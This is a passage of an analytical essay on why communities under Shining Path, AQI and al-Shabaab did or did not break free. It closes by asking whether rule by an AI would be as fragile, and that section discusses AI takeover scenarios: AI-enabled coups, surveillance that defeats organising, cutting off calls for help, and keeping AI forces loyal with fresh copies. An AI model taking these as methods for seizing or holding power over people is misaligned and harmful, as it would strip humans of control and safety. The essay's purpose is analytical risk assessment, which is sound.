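Local stories can determine whether villagers see a killing as abuse. Villagers had welcomed Shining Path's punishment of cattle thieves and corrupt judges. If the party killed a community's president, his supporters would call it murder, but a family that thought he had stolen their land might call it justice. So Zech's argument complements the one about abuse by adding a step between what the insurgents did and how people decided to respond.

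He used hundreds of testimonies from the truth commission's archive and conducted nearly two hundred interviews with patrol members, community leaders, military officials and civilians. He also went out with present-day patrols in the mountains and the jungle. From this evidence, he traced 11 communities, including Uchuraccay, Anchihuay and Pichiwillca, from 1980 to 2000 and compared changes in their stories and institutions with the form their resistance took.

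Zech tests his argument against explanations that stress power, threat and opportunism. He measures threat with yearly district-level counts of violent incidents by militants, state forces and armed civilians. If threat alone explained the patrols, they should have risen and fallen with those counts, and communities facing similar violence should have behaved alike. If opportunism explained them, communities should have armed themselves when a patrol offered them the most to gain, such as a rival's cattle or the army's favour. Zech concludes that ideas and identities had a causal role of their own.

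Following the same village over twenty years is a strong test, because things that hardly change, such as its altitude, cannot explain why it fought in one year and not in another. But district counts are a crude measure of threat. A village may organise because a rumour from the next valley leads it to expect an attack. Two villages with the same count could have had very different reasons to be afraid, and a resulting difference in whether they organised would look like the effect of their stories.

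Zech's choice of communities also limits what he can explain. All 11 are in Huanta and La Mar, the two provinces at the heart of the northern movement. He can use them to explain why one northern village organised earlier or differently from another, but he has none from Cangallo or Vilcashuamán for comparison. The regional split may have the same causes as the differences within the north, or it may have more to do with the marines.

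The effect of religion is similarly hard to establish. In his regional narratives, Zech compares the shares of Catholics and evangelical Christians in selected districts in 1981 and 1993. Many of the first fighters at Anchihuay and Chikintirca were evangelicals, and a congregation could well have supplied both a reason to resist and a group of people who trusted one another. But a change in those shares between the two dates could equally have resulted from the war, because frightened and uprooted people may have turned to the churches after the fighting began.

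The argument about institutions has support from outside Ayacucho. *A Self-defense Network against Terrorism and Crime* (Escalante 2023) starts from the common finding that small groups can keep order by informal agreement but larger ones need something like a state. Escalante uses a Peruvian case to argue that effective security can grow from rules and institutions that people build from below. Zech notes that some people credit the unarmed rondas of Cajamarca with limiting Shining Path's expansion into the north. But Cajamarca was also far from the party's base, so the patrols may deserve only part of the credit.

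Good institutions explain a community's ability to act together better than its choice to fight the insurgents. The same institutions can lead it to side with the insurgents, as happened at Chupacc when the village followed its municipal agent.

### Abuse as a cause, and the limits of memory

Abuse by Shining Path is most convincing as an explanation for the earliest revolts. Communities rose within months of Shining Path killing their authorities, before soldiers were organising anyone. Abuse is a much less convincing explanation for the patrols that appeared in 1984 or 1992, when communities also had the army and their neighbours to fear. In the centre-south, years of abuse did not produce a general revolt. Abuse helps to explain why many people wanted to be rid of Shining Path, but it is a poor guide to which communities organised, and when.

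Almost everything known about the peasants' motives comes from what they said later. Fumerton describes the average patrol member as concerned above all with his life, family, property and village. A higher sense of mission tends to emerge during the war, and people often construct it strategically to support claims they want to make. A veteran who says in an interview that he rose to defend his country may sincerely believe it, but he may have come to believe it only after the patrol formed.

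Witnesses had reasons to remember acting more or less freely than they did. A community that wanted recognition or compensation had reason to say that it had risen on its own and to play down the years when it fed Shining Path. A man accused of killing a neighbour had reason to say that the army gave him no choice. Del Pino's and the commission's witnesses gave both kinds of account, and there is often no independent way to check them.

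People also get dates wrong. The patrol president of Vinchos misdated the first patrols by at least two years, less than a decade after the event. Errors of that size matter because the explanations differ mainly over what came first. If a village founded its patrol after the soldiers came but remembers founding it before, a patrol formed on the soldiers' orders can be mistaken for a revolt.

Researchers also hear from only some of the people involved. Fumerton lived in the district of Tambo for nearly ten months and chose interviewees for what they could tell him, including senior patrol members, army officers and members of mothers' clubs. This is a sensible way to learn how patrols worked, but it does not show how many members had volunteered. Local interviews also leave out the dead and the many displaced people who never came back, and communities that never formed a patrol have no commanders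 who could explain why.

Documents written at the time help somewhat. Fumerton used a patrol commander's diary and the regular reports that committees wrote for officers at the local military posts. These record events more reliably than memory does, but a committee was unlikely to tell an officer that its men patrolled only because they were afraid of him.

*What are the Long-Term Legacies of Political Violence in Peru?*, from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), describes a newer survey that IPA and Schubiger conducted with 800 villagers in Ayacucho, with results due in 2025. Villagers answered questions about their trust in state institutions and support for armed governance, rather than recalling their motives. They also chose between hypothetical candidates for district mayor who differed in ethnicity, education and experience in politics and security. The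 answers could show whether the war still affects what people think of the state and of armed men, but not why their parents' villages formed patrols. Explaining that would take a dated record of killings by each side, garrisons and first patrols for every community, including those in the centre-south that waited to form them.

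## Abused populations that did not break free, and revolts that were reversed

Most accounts of Anbar and the Andes work backward from a successful revolt to its cause. Abuse nearly always appears in them, but that does not tell us how often abuse leads to a successful revolt. The communities of Ayacucho's centre-south endured Shining Path for years without a general revolt, and they are rarely included in these accounts.

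Suppose, with invented numbers, that armed groups rule 200 villages and treat 100 of them brutally. Ten of the brutalised villages break free, and so does one of the others. Brutality made a successful revolt ten times as likely, but 90 of the 100 brutalised villages are still under their rulers. Someone who studies only the 11 successes will find that 10 of them had suffered badly, and may conclude that brutality brings rulers down.

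Failures are also harder to study. The sheikhs who won in Anbar survived and gave interviews, but people still under an armed group cannot speak freely, and some of the communities that failed no longer exist.

The cases in this section have the opposite bias, because in each one the armed group kept control for years or won it back. They can't supply the missing failure rate either, but they can show whether severe abuse and a wish to escape are enough for people to break free. They also include places and periods where the same people did fight.

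### The captive Asháninka

Of about 55,000 Asháninka in Peru's central jungle, roughly 6,000 died in the war and Shining Path held about 5,000 captive at some point, according to the truth commission's (CVR) *El caso de los asháninkas de la selva central*. Between 30 and 40 Asháninka communities disappeared. Villasante's *La violencia política en la selva central del Perú 1980-2000* (2019) puts the dead at about 7,000. In her doctoral thesis, *Prohibida la tristeza* (2021), Macher Batanero uses census figures to suggest that Shining Path may have subjugated about 18,000 people along the Ene river, including settlers, but she warns that nobody has precise numbers.

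The first Shining Path members to reach the Ene valley arrived among settlers who grew coca there. Between 1985 and 1988 its commanders killed alleged criminals and informers in the settlers' villages and drove out the drug traffickers. The Asháninka feared Shining Path but were also drawn to it, since many of them saw the settlers as invaders who had brought prostitution and abuse.

The party then recruited people whom the Asháninka trusted. In the community of Otica it won over a health worker, whom the commission calls HP. When Shining Path looted the clinic there in October 1987, HP persuaded his neighbours that it had been a mistake. They elected him president that year, and he later told them that the party was creating a "new state" that they had to accept. One villager told the commission that people could hardly refuse, because HP was the chief. A trusted leader can bring a village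 under an armed group as well as into a revolt.

In February 1989 Shining Path killed the president of the Ene valley's Asháninka federation. Most settlers who disliked the group had already left. The Asháninka, however, had no relatives in the towns, and the group had closed the airstrips and restricted travel on the river. In September 1991 the priest Mariano Gagnon helped 169 people from the mission at Cutivireni escape by air to another people's territory.

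During 1990 Asháninka fighters attacked Shining Path's main force several times. Each time, it withdrew into the forest and forced the communities under its control to go too. Fourteen of the 35 communities on the upper Tambo river and all 30 on the Ene disappeared, and about 10,000 people either went with Shining Path or fled. The attacks, by fighters too weak to hold the ground, seem to have left many people worse off.

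In the forest the commanders divided the captives into small "platoons" of families. Each had a ring of huts, a lookout post fifteen minutes' walk away and passwords that changed every week. The day began at three in the morning, when people packed their belongings into baskets in case the army came. They ate at five, after the commanders had taken the best food, and worked in the fields from eight until three in the afternoon. They had to hand over whatever they grew or caught. Many starved, and some children ate earth.

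Every week the members of a platoon had to accuse one another, even their own relatives, of faults. They also had to criticise themselves, and one woman said that anyone who did so a third time suffered violence. Commanders treated a thoughtful expression as a sign that someone was planning to escape, and they punished sadness and loss of appetite. After an execution they made the victim's family laugh, drink and cheer the party.

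Macher analysed 293 testimonies that people from the area had given to the commission. She found that the party also punished friendship, because it saw friends as a threat to discipline. Armed guards watched the captives day and night, and the captives did not know where they were. Commanders killed sick people who could no longer work, and made the closest relative of a condemned person carry out the execution as proof of loyalty.

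The women in her study hid food, wept in secret, and passed on news through relatives who served in the party's forces. They despised the commanders, who preached equality but ate and dressed better than everyone else. Kuran uses this kind of hidden dislike to explain sudden revolutions, yet Macher found that the women resisted individually and never organised. Knowing that others felt the same would have lowered the risk of acting, but the ban on friendship and the weekly accusations made that very hard to find out.

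So many obedient captives died that the earlier decision rule seems to predict a revolt. The rule assumes that a household loses the same amount, L, whether the group kills a member who obeyed or punishes the household for turning. In the camps the punishment could fall on several relatives. If L′ is the loss from a reprisal, then a household without pay turns when

q < (T + dL)/L′.

Suppose T and L keep their earlier values of 10 and 100, but the risk of death for those who obey, d, rises to 0.40. If a reprisal kills one person, L′ is 100 and the household turns at any risk of reprisal, q, below 0.50. If it kills three, L′ is 300 and the household turns only if q is below about 0.17. A group can therefore make obedience very dangerous and still deter people from turning, as long as it punishes families for what one member does.

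Some captives reasoned this way. Pablo Santoma, a leader whom Shining Path captured in 1990, had a chance to escape from Anapati but refused because the party would have blamed a man there and might have killed his family. The party then executed Santoma. Several women told the commission that they fled only after all their children had died, when they had nothing left to lose.

Two of Shining Path's own commanders organised the best-documented mass escape, in February 1993. Máximo and Javier, who each led a group of captives from Otica, told the men to build rafts, hide them and say nothing, even to their wives. On the night of the escape, Javier's brother Jesús arrived with the party's local force and guessed the plan. Javier says he found his brother dead on the riverbank, while others remember that Javier killed him. About 187 people reached Poyeni, on the Tambo river, and about 147 stayed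 behind. Because Máximo and Javier already gave the orders, none of the captives had to be the first to admit wanting to leave. Shining Path responded to such escapes by separating families, so that it could punish those who remained.

The fugitives were still in danger after they escaped. The patrol at Poyeni let the people from Otica in because some patrol members knew the group, but a professional who later worked in Otica said the patrols had killed commanders who arrived with refugees from other communities. Shining Path had told the captives that soldiers would kill them. That was mostly false, but some women reported sexual violence at army bases.

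Most captives got out because the party was losing the war. The police captured its leader, Abimael Guzmán, in September 1992, and his later peace agreement with the government split the party. Helicopters dropped leaflets promising protection, and the army and the patrols advanced up the rivers. According to the CVR, they recovered about 3,000 captives in the Ene valley in 1993 alone. Macher lists nearly 5,000 people rescued between 1993 and 1995. One group of commanders let more than a hundred people go, leading them out blindfolded. The security forces were still finding captives in 2015, when they rescued 54 people, 34 of them children or adolescents.

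Where Shining Path did not have control, the Asháninka fought it. On the Gran Pajonal plateau they rejected the party outright. Killing leaders had opposite effects in different places. Early in 1990 the Túpac Amaru Revolutionary Movement, a smaller rebel group, killed Alejandro Calderón, a paramount chief in the province of Oxapampa. The Asháninka there formed an army, and the rebels admitted their mistake and withdrew. The same year, sixty Shining Path fighters under HP attacked a congress of the Tambo river's Asháninka federation, which had just denounced the party. They captured Santoma and two others and later executed all three. The federation's leaders had wanted an army since late 1989 but could not organise one while HP was among them. Now one formed around Poyeni, just beyond the area Shining Path controlled, and the party never got past it.

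But when Shining Path killed the president of the Ene federation in 1989, no such army formed in the valley. Patrols that appeared there later took their orders from the army and the settlers' patrols. This suggests that murdering a leader provokes a revolt if his followers still have a safe place to organise, and otherwise helps to prevent one. The evidence is only three killings, and other differences may have mattered, since the Ene had more settlers and a longer party presence than the lower Tambo.

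Much of this comes from testimony that former captives gave years later, when their neighbours suspected them of being terrorists. They had a strong reason to stress that they had been forced and to say less about the early period, when some of them sympathised with the party, though the commission describes that sympathy too. The condition of the people soldiers found is harder to dismiss. Most were women and children suffering from malnutrition and diseases such as tuberculosis and malaria.

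### Iraq after the Americans left

The tribes of Anbar broke free of jihadist rule once, then came under it again. Many of the men who had fought AQI in Anbar in 2006 had joined the regular police, but the Sons of Iraq elsewhere depended on the Shia-led government in Baghdad to keep paying them. In *The Role of Iraqi Tribes after the Islamic State's Ascendance* (2015), Daveed Gartenstein-Ross and Sterling Jensen write that from 2010 Baghdad stripped fighters of their ranks, cut their pay, seized their weapons, delayed giving them government jobs and arrested some on suspicion of supporting terrorists. Jensen had worked for US forces in Anbar from 2006 to 2008, so he had reason to think well of these fighters.

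AQI threatened to kill the guards but offered those who changed sides more than the government paid, and hundreds accepted. It killed 54 members of the Awakening between July and September 2013. One was Sheikh Hazem Hajem al-Jawali, who had helped establish the movement around Kirkuk. A caller who said he was an AQI leader told him to resign or face the consequences, and he refused. On 19 August gunmen cut off his car on the way to a market and killed him and his three-year-old niece.

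Threats of this kind work better when the victim has a way out. A man who expects AQI to kill him whatever he does may as well fight, but one who can resign or switch sides has something to lose by fighting. AQI had made policemen in Ramadi a similar offer years earlier. In the decision rule, such an offer lowers d for those who give in, while the assassinations keep q high for those who don't.

AQI also tried to make people ashamed of having joined the Awakening. Whiteside (2018), in *Nine Bullets for the Traitors, One for the Enemy*, traces a ten-year campaign to turn the Arabic word for the Awakening, "Sahwa", into an insult for Sunnis who betrayed their own people. He argues that the campaign, alongside subversion and terror, reduced local support for the group's Sunni rivals and helped the caliphate to rise. The campaign appealed most to Sunnis after 2010, as sectarian tension grew.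 Baghdad's conduct was also giving them reasons to regret the alliance, so it is hard to tell how much the propaganda achieved by itself.

US troops left Iraq in December 2011, and the government almost immediately issued an arrest warrant for Vice President Tareq al-Hashimi, the most senior Sunni politician. A year later it ordered the arrest of the Sunni finance minister's bodyguards, and large peaceful protests began in Anbar. Several Awakening leaders supported them, including Sattar's brother Ahmed. AQI's supporters soon infiltrated the protest camps. Many organisers disliked this, but they knew nobody would protect them if they confronted AQI.

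In January 2014, while Iraqi forces were clearing the protest camps, AQI captured Fallujah, which let it pose as the Sunnis' defender. In June the group, now calling itself the Islamic State, took Mosul with help from some of Anbar's tribes, including men who had fought it before the Awakening. Zaydan al-Jibouri, a tribal leader, explained why some of his men had joined: "IS only kills you. The Iraqi government kills you and rapes your women." The sheikhs could turn to the Americans in 2006, but in 2014 the nearest force that could fight the Islamic State was the Iraqi government's, which many of them feared more.

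Some tribes resisted anyway. The Albu Nimr around Hit, whose first revolt had collapsed in 2004, fought the Islamic State's advance through Anbar ten years later. On 27 October 2014 the Islamic State rounded up 1,500 families in the captured village of Zuwayrah. Two days later it paraded more than forty of the tribe's fighters through Hit and shot them in the central square. Over the following days it killed groups of 16 to 75 people, including women and children, and forced residents to watch some of the executions.

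Gartenstein-Ross and Jensen put the death toll at more than 700 people in under twenty days. The killings they list, from 29 October to 13 November, add up to about 460, so their total must include deaths they don't list. Either number would be a large share of the fighting men in one tribe, even though some of the dead were civilians.

The group also went after the Albu Mahal at al-Qaim, the Albu Nimr at Hit and the Albu Risha at Ramadi, families that had supplied policemen during the Awakening. They had declared themselves publicly in 2005 and 2006, so everyone knew who they were. A successful revolt can therefore make the next one more dangerous, because if the old ruler returns, it knows who led the first.

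According to the same article, attacks on civilians in Anbar rose 57 percent between February and August 2006, just before Sattar's declaration. By the autumn of 2014 the group was killing Sunnis on a much larger scale, and Gartenstein-Ross and Jensen think it had alienated the tribes even faster than AQI had. If abuse alone caused successful revolts, the second rising should have come sooner and spread further than the first.

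No comparable rising drove the Islamic State out from within. The Iraqi government withheld weapons from tribes that were fighting the group, saying the weapons might end up in its hands. The fear had some basis, since most tribes had members on both sides, and the group promised younger men that they would replace their elders. Tribesmen fought beside Iraqi troops and police near Ramadi in late 2014 and early 2015, but the group took the city in May 2015. It lost Anbar's towns only when Iraqi forces and some tribal fighters, with American-led air support, attacked them over the next two and a half years.

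Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State drew opposite lessons from AQI's defeat in 2007–08. Al-Qaeda told its affiliates to be gentler. Its commander in North Africa scolded his fighters in Mali in 2012 for imposing religious law so harshly that people would hate them. The Islamic State seems to have concluded that AQI had killed too few of its opponents, and Gartenstein-Ross and Jensen consider this a mistake the United States could exploit. But the population did not overthrow the Islamic State, which suggests that harsher methods can keep a ruler in power until a stronger army arrives.

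### Somalia since 2022

In 2022 clans in central Somalia fought al-Shabaab, an al-Qaeda affiliate that had ruled much of the countryside there. That August President Hassan Sheikh Mohamud declared "all-out war" on the group. By the end of 2023, government troops and clan militias known as *macawisley*, with foreign support, had captured large parts of central Somalia, according to Somaliguardian's *Somalia’s 2026 security impasse*. Some officials boasted that al-Shabaab would lose all its territory by mid-2024.

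In February 2025 al-Shabaab launched a surprise attack, and it later retook most of what it had lost. Saxafi Media's *New Chapter, Same Stalemate*, which reprints the opening of a report by the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, says the government had struggled to hold the territory and overstretched its army. Kaab TV's *The Clan Ceiling* adds that the government could retake towns but struggled to convince residents that its authority would outlast its operations. Residents of Hit and Hadithah had doubted the Marines for the same reason in 2004.

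In December 2025 and January 2026 al-Shabaab was advancing towards the coast north-east of Mogadishu, the capital. The European Union's asylum agency (EUAA) reports that the group recaptured the town of Nuur Dugle and cut a main road to Mogadishu. The government then secured the area around the city, and the war settled into a stalemate. International Crisis Group's *New Chapter, Same Stalemate* (30 June 2026) finds that much of central Somalia remains under al-Shabaab's control.

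Crisis Group also finds that al-Shabaab has improved its relations with the people it rules and relies less on coercion, which has helped to entrench its control. This fits the abuse explanation, since milder rulers should keep more support. But al-Shabaab also became harder to dislodge as foreign aid to the government shrank and political infighting grew, so nobody can say how much of its recovery came from the change in its conduct. Al-Shabaab may also be gentler only while it faces a serious rival, as Atiyah had advised Zarqawi to be.

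The clans that had fought al-Shabaab have struggled since. In *The Hawadle Clan is Trapped Between Al-Shabaab and Villa Somalia*, an opinion article of October 2026, Ahmed Siad argues that the Hawadle clan, which bore the brunt of the fighting in the central region of Hiiraan, felt betrayed by the government and allied with al-Shabaab to survive. Siad is only one commentator, and a whole clan rarely acts as one. In July WardheerNews' *Government Forces, Local Militias Ambush Al-Shabaab Fighters in Hiiraan* (2026) reported macawisley fighting alongside the army there. In August al-Shabaab said it had taken the village of Teedaan in Hiiraan and killed 41 soldiers and allied local fighters, a claim that allAfrica's *Al-Shabaab Claims Capture of Strategic Village in Central Somalia* (2026) could not confirm. Some of the militias were evidently still resisting that summer, even if others had come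 to terms with al-Shabaab.

### What the successful revolts had

The next table sets these cases beside two of the successful revolts.

| Case | Could people organise? | Who protected them? | What the ruling group did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramadi, 2006–07 | Yes, through sheikhs and kin | US troops living in the city | Kept killing sheikhs | AQI lost the city |
| Tulumayo, 1990 | Yes, villages were still together | The army, after about two months | Blocked trade and limited sowing | Shining Path left |
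| Ene captives, early 1990s | Hardly, the party divided them and punished friendship | Nobody, until the army and patrols advanced | Split up families after escapes | Most left through rescue or release |
| Anbar, 2014 | Partly, many tribes were divided | A government that withheld weapons | Killed hundreds of people from a tribe that resisted | Control held until armies returned |
| Central Somalia, 2022–26 | Yes, through clan militias | Government troops who could not hold the ground | Attacked by surprise and ruled more mildly | Most gains lost |

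Surveillance best explains why the captives in the Ene forest did not break free. Tulumayo's villagers had also lived under Shining Path's full control, but they were still in their own villages and could meet in secret, while the captives could seldom meet. Such total control takes many fighters, though. The party had to keep an armed force in the camps, and when it had too few fighters to guard so many groups, it began to merge them, and captives found it easier to flee. Close surveillance cannot explain the outcome in Somalia, where clans already had their own militias.

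Exemplary killing alone does not explain why some revolts failed and others succeeded. AQI murdered sheikhs in Ramadi before and after September 2006, and the movement survived the killing of Sattar himself. The Islamic State's massacre of the Albu Nimr was much larger, but it probably worked because nobody came to help the tribe. When AQI attacked the tribe at Sufia, American troops came to its aid the same day, and its neighbours then joined the revolt.

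In all three cases where control held or returned, a reliable protector was missing or had left. This is the most consistent difference, but protection is easy to judge in hindsight, because anyone can say that a failed revolt's protector was too weak. Somalia is the hardest case to classify, because the clans had government troops and foreign support beside them and still lost most of the ground. The best independent sign of weak protection there is that residents doubted the government would stay, which a researcher could in principle ask them about before an offensive.

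The ruling groups also learned from their losses, so a method that worked once may fail the next time. The Islamic State hunted down the families behind the first Awakening, Shining Path separated relatives after escapes, and al-Shabaab spent much of 2023 and 2024 working out how to undermine the government in the areas it had lost. People who want to revolt learn too, but a defeated village often loses the leaders who understood what went wrong.

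Somalia may soon provide a further test of the protection explanation. The UN Security Council has authorised the African Union force that supports the Somali army only until 31 December 2026 (Dhaysane, 2026, *Somalia security operations kill at least 28 al-Shabaab terrorists*). Africa Confidential's *Al Shabaab tests Hassan Sheikh's resolve as troop drawdown nears* (2026) reports that al-Shabaab's staying power is complicating any exit. If the foreign troops leave and nobody replaces them, the explanation predicts that more clans will make peace with al-Shabaab, however much they dislike it.

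## Whether control by an AI would be as fragile

No AI has ever ruled a population, so any forecast of how long its rule would last is an argument by analogy. Anbar and the Andes show what helped people overthrow AQI and Shining Path. We can ask how much of that people ruled by an AI would still have, though these two cases can't establish whether they would overthrow it.

An AI would control people, in the sense used so far, if it could keep its rivals out of a place and punish disobedience there. It might do this with robots, with human police who took its orders, or by cutting off people's money and electricity. Much of the writing deals with a related case, in which a human ruler uses AI to stay in power. Most of the arguments apply to both, but an AI ruler's machines would have to obey another machine rather than a person.

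The argument that an AI's control would be fragile needs five premises:

1. The ruler needs the help of the people it rules.
2. It preys on them, and they can see that it does.
3. They can organise before it finds and kills the organisers.
4. Somebody outside can protect those who rise.
5. Some of the ruler's own forces will desert it.

A revolt can survive without one of these, at least for a while, as the Tulumayo rebels did when they had no protector for about two months. But each premise that fails for an AI removes a reason to expect a revolt against it to succeed.

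### Whether an AI would need people's help

AQI and Shining Path needed food, recruits and silence from the people they ruled, and governments need more than that. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even totalitarian states need human agents to staff their security forces. A government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers come from, because the soldiers might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens' taxes, and can give their citizens less attention.

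Advanced AI would remove this limit, according to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize a country. A ruler could replace soldiers, officials and workers with AI systems, and later replace even the allies who had helped him to power. Strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve nothing. The report is about systems far more capable than those of April 2025. These systems could outdo the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and could control robots able to do a soldier's job. But a coup could succeed before machines had replaced the whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could stop the rest from intervening.

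An AI could depend on people to varying degrees, and *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives a way to measure this. The paper models whether people would stay as well off as they were before AI if a far more capable AI did not care about them. In the model, people get a share x of one unit of resources and the AI keeps 1 − x. The AI produces κ for each unit it keeps if people get at least m, the share needed to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If they get less, it produces only θκ per unit. So θ measures the AI's independence, from 0, when it can produce nothing without people, to 1, when it loses nothing by doing without them.

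Theorem 1 compares two outcomes. If the AI takes everything and does without people, it produces θκ. If it gives them a share x and they cooperate, it produces κ(1 − x). An AI that doesn't care about people will therefore share only if

1 − x > θ, or equivalently x < 1 − θ.

Because κ cancels, the AI's capability has no direct effect on the most it would give. Let h be the share people need to be as well off as they were before AI. An arrangement that leaves both sides better off is possible if, and only if,

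θ < 1 − max(m, h).

Suppose m = 0.1 and AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands. In the function Mohseni uses for calculations, people need a fifth of the resources to live as well as they once did on all of them, so h = 0.2. An AI with θ = 0.5 would concede at most half of the resources, which is more than enough for a bargain. At θ = 0.9 it would concede at most a tenth, which is half of what people need.

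The second part of the theorem allows for conflict. Let γ be the fraction of the AI's potential output that people could make it lose if relations broke down. The AI will give up to 1 − θ + γ, so a credible threat can make up for the AI's reduced dependence on people. Once θ = 1, people can keep their old standard of living only if γ is greater than h. For example, if the AI could produce 100 and saboteurs could destroy 30 of that, γ is 0.3 and the threat is strong enough. If the AI's output grows to 1,000 and the saboteurs can still destroy only 30, γ falls to 0.03 and the AI can ignore them.

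Mohseni assumes, without proving it in the theorem, that θ will rise as AI improves, and grants that new tasks for people might keep appearing. The theorem also gives only the most an AI would be willing to share, and people may get less. Another result in the same paper is that an AI with enough bargaining power will give people only what keeps them working, or what they could keep without a deal if that is more. Either amount could be less than they had before AI, even if the AI depended on them completely. Shining Path similarly lived on the crops of its Asháninka captives while many of them starved.

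The basic model treats humanity as a single bargaining party, but villages under an armed group were never one. When Mohseni drops that assumption, only people who control something the AI cannot get elsewhere have leverage. If several identical groups can supply the same input, they undercut one another and none of them gains from being needed. In a worked example, a small group that controls a scarce input stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is almost independent of humans, while everyone else depends on the AI caring about them at a much earlier stage. A strike by the people who run chip factories might therefore threaten a ruling AI more than a revolt by a whole province.

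The forum post *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* suggests that robot soldiers may follow orders that human soldiers would refuse, and that finding and killing dissenters may come to require few resources. One commenter replied that no number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or displace everyone. The commenter is probably right that mines and power lines are hard to guard, but armed groups have been willing to kill and displace many people. Shining Path moved whole communities into the forest, and the Islamic State killed hundreds of people from one tribe. An AI that had no use for the local people would lose less by doing such things than those groups did.

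### Whether people would see themselves as victims

Olson's stationary bandit leaves his victims enough to plant again because he wants a share of the next harvest. An AI that had no use for the harvest would lack that reason for restraint. Mohseni mentions American horses and mules, most of which disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

But an AI with no reason to spare people might also have no reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts that an AI might leave people alone if it could get everything it wanted without touching what they own. Harm becomes likely if the AI has an open-ended goal, because it could always use more land, energy and materials to pursue it. Nobody knows which kind of goal a ruling AI would have, so the premise that it would turn predatory is a guess.

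If it did, people might not recognise what was happening. AQI whipped people in the street, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so that necessities become unaffordable while the economy grows. The villagers of Tulumayo revolted within weeks of a roadblock that stopped them from selling potatoes. If prices rose over ten years, people would have no single event to react to and no commander to blame.

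Kulveit's group also imagines a state in which AI systems have taken over most of the administration. Crime and petty corruption fall, public services improve and elections continue, but citizens have less and less influence over what the state does. Many people would accept this, so it would not count as predation. If the AI systems later took more, citizens would already have lost many of their means of resisting.

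An AI might also be milder than AQI because its subordinates obeyed it. Shining Path's untrained local commanders used its power in their own feuds, and AQI's men went on killing sheikhs after Atiyah had advised against it. An AI that worked through reliable copies of itself could follow such advice, and the copies would have no family or land disputes of their own to pursue.

Persuasion might hide whatever harm remained. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very rapid technological progress would bring, says AI could give anyone the equivalent of an army of skilled lawyers, lobbyists and marketers to argue for any falsehood. It also says people might respond by becoming more stubborn and distrustful. AQI's campaign against the word "Sahwa" appealed to Sunnis most once Baghdad was mistreating them. This suggests that propaganda works better when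 it builds on a real grievance, and that it could shift the blame for high prices more easily than for a public whipping.

### Whether people could organise in time

The best evidence on this premise comes from a human government that used AI. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied facial recognition in China by combining a database of local unrest with records of what public security agencies bought. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*, the data included 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

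The researchers first asked whether unrest led the police to buy more of the technology. It did, and most of the increase came in the quarter just after an episode. Places with unrest might also have been growing faster or might have planned to buy cameras anyway, so the researchers used the weather as a check, because some weather makes protests more likely but is unlikely to affect police budgets in any other way. Unrest predicted from local weather was followed by similar increases.

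They then asked whether the technology reduced later unrest. Police buy the most where they expect trouble, so comparing places with more and less of it would mislead. The researchers instead looked at times when the weather favoured protest. Such weather produced less unrest in prefectures whose police had already accumulated more facial-recognition AI. AI bought by other government agencies made no such difference, which is evidence that these places were not calmer for some general reason, such as wealth. Past unrest did not explain the result either.

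The agencies that bought more of the technology also hired fewer police afterwards and moved towards skilled desk jobs. This matters for the other premises too, because a ruler who employs fewer officers depends on fewer people who might refuse an order.

The study is limited as evidence about an AI ruler because it concerns protests, not armed revolt, in a country the government already firmly controlled. The unrest database draws on news reports, so the study would overstate the effect if the same places also became better at suppressing news. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI, at least so far. But the effect they found counts against the fragility argument, and it came from systems that did little more than recognise faces.

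Better surveillance could stop most conspiracies even if it missed most conspirators. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an organiser has to approach sixty households in secret, and one leak is enough to get everybody killed. If the ruler has a 1 percent chance of learning of each approach, the chance that all sixty stay secret is 0.99 to the power of 60, or about 55 percent. If the ruler has a 10 percent chance, it falls to about 0.2 percent.

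Shining Path achieved something like this in the Ene camps, but only by keeping many armed guards there. Cameras, microphones and software that reads messages would need far fewer people, perhaps none.

A common reply is that people would unite against a hostile AI more readily than they do in civil wars, where interests conflict, because nearly everybody would suffer under it. A shared enemy would help, and there would be no Shia militia or abusive army to drive people back to the AI's side. But most of the Asháninka captives seem to have shared an interest in escaping, and this did not solve the problem of finding out whom they could trust.

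### Whether a protector would exist

If an AI controlled only one region, outside governments that feared being next, or that wanted the region's resources, would have reason to back a revolt, and so might other AIs. The position of its subjects would resemble that of the tribes of Anbar, who found that a foreign army nearby helped them little until it committed to staying.

The protectors in Iraq and Peru also had a large military advantage over their enemy. AQI could kill Americans, but it could not drive a determined brigade out of Ramadi. An AI able to seize a region from a modern state would probably be much harder to fight, and it might deter outsiders altogether if it had weapons that could reach their cities.

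An AI might also be able to stop people from calling for help. The tribe at Sufia survived because news of the attack reached the Americans, partly by telephone. An AI that ran the telephone network could have cut off the calls or made false ones.

People ruled by an AI with no rivals left would have no other armed force to turn to. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes how rivals could disappear if one country or coalition became more powerful than the rest of the world combined and acted as a world government. Without competition from other states, its constitution could last for an extremely long time. Forethought warns that a successful coup in the country leading AI development could eventually give the coup's leaders control over the rest of the world. In either case, nobody outside could send troops, shelter refugees or smuggle in weapons. Even the Asháninka captives,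 who had almost nothing else, had an army advancing up the rivers. The nearest historical parallel may be Tanzania, where resentful peasants had no armed rival to join.

Several AIs with different goals might compete, and people could then play one against another, or at least get one to support them. But they might not end up better off. The Americans, for example, backed the tribes of Anbar for their own reasons and then left.

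### Whether an AI's forces would desert

Fighters leave armed groups out of disgust or fear, for pay, or because of family ties. Some Shining Path commanders joined the rebels in Tulumayo or helped captives escape from the Ene camps.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests in a footnote that a regime could keep its AI workforce loyal by saving a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and continually replacing the workforce with fresh copies. A human guard may change his mind after watching a massacre, but a fresh copy would have no memory of it.

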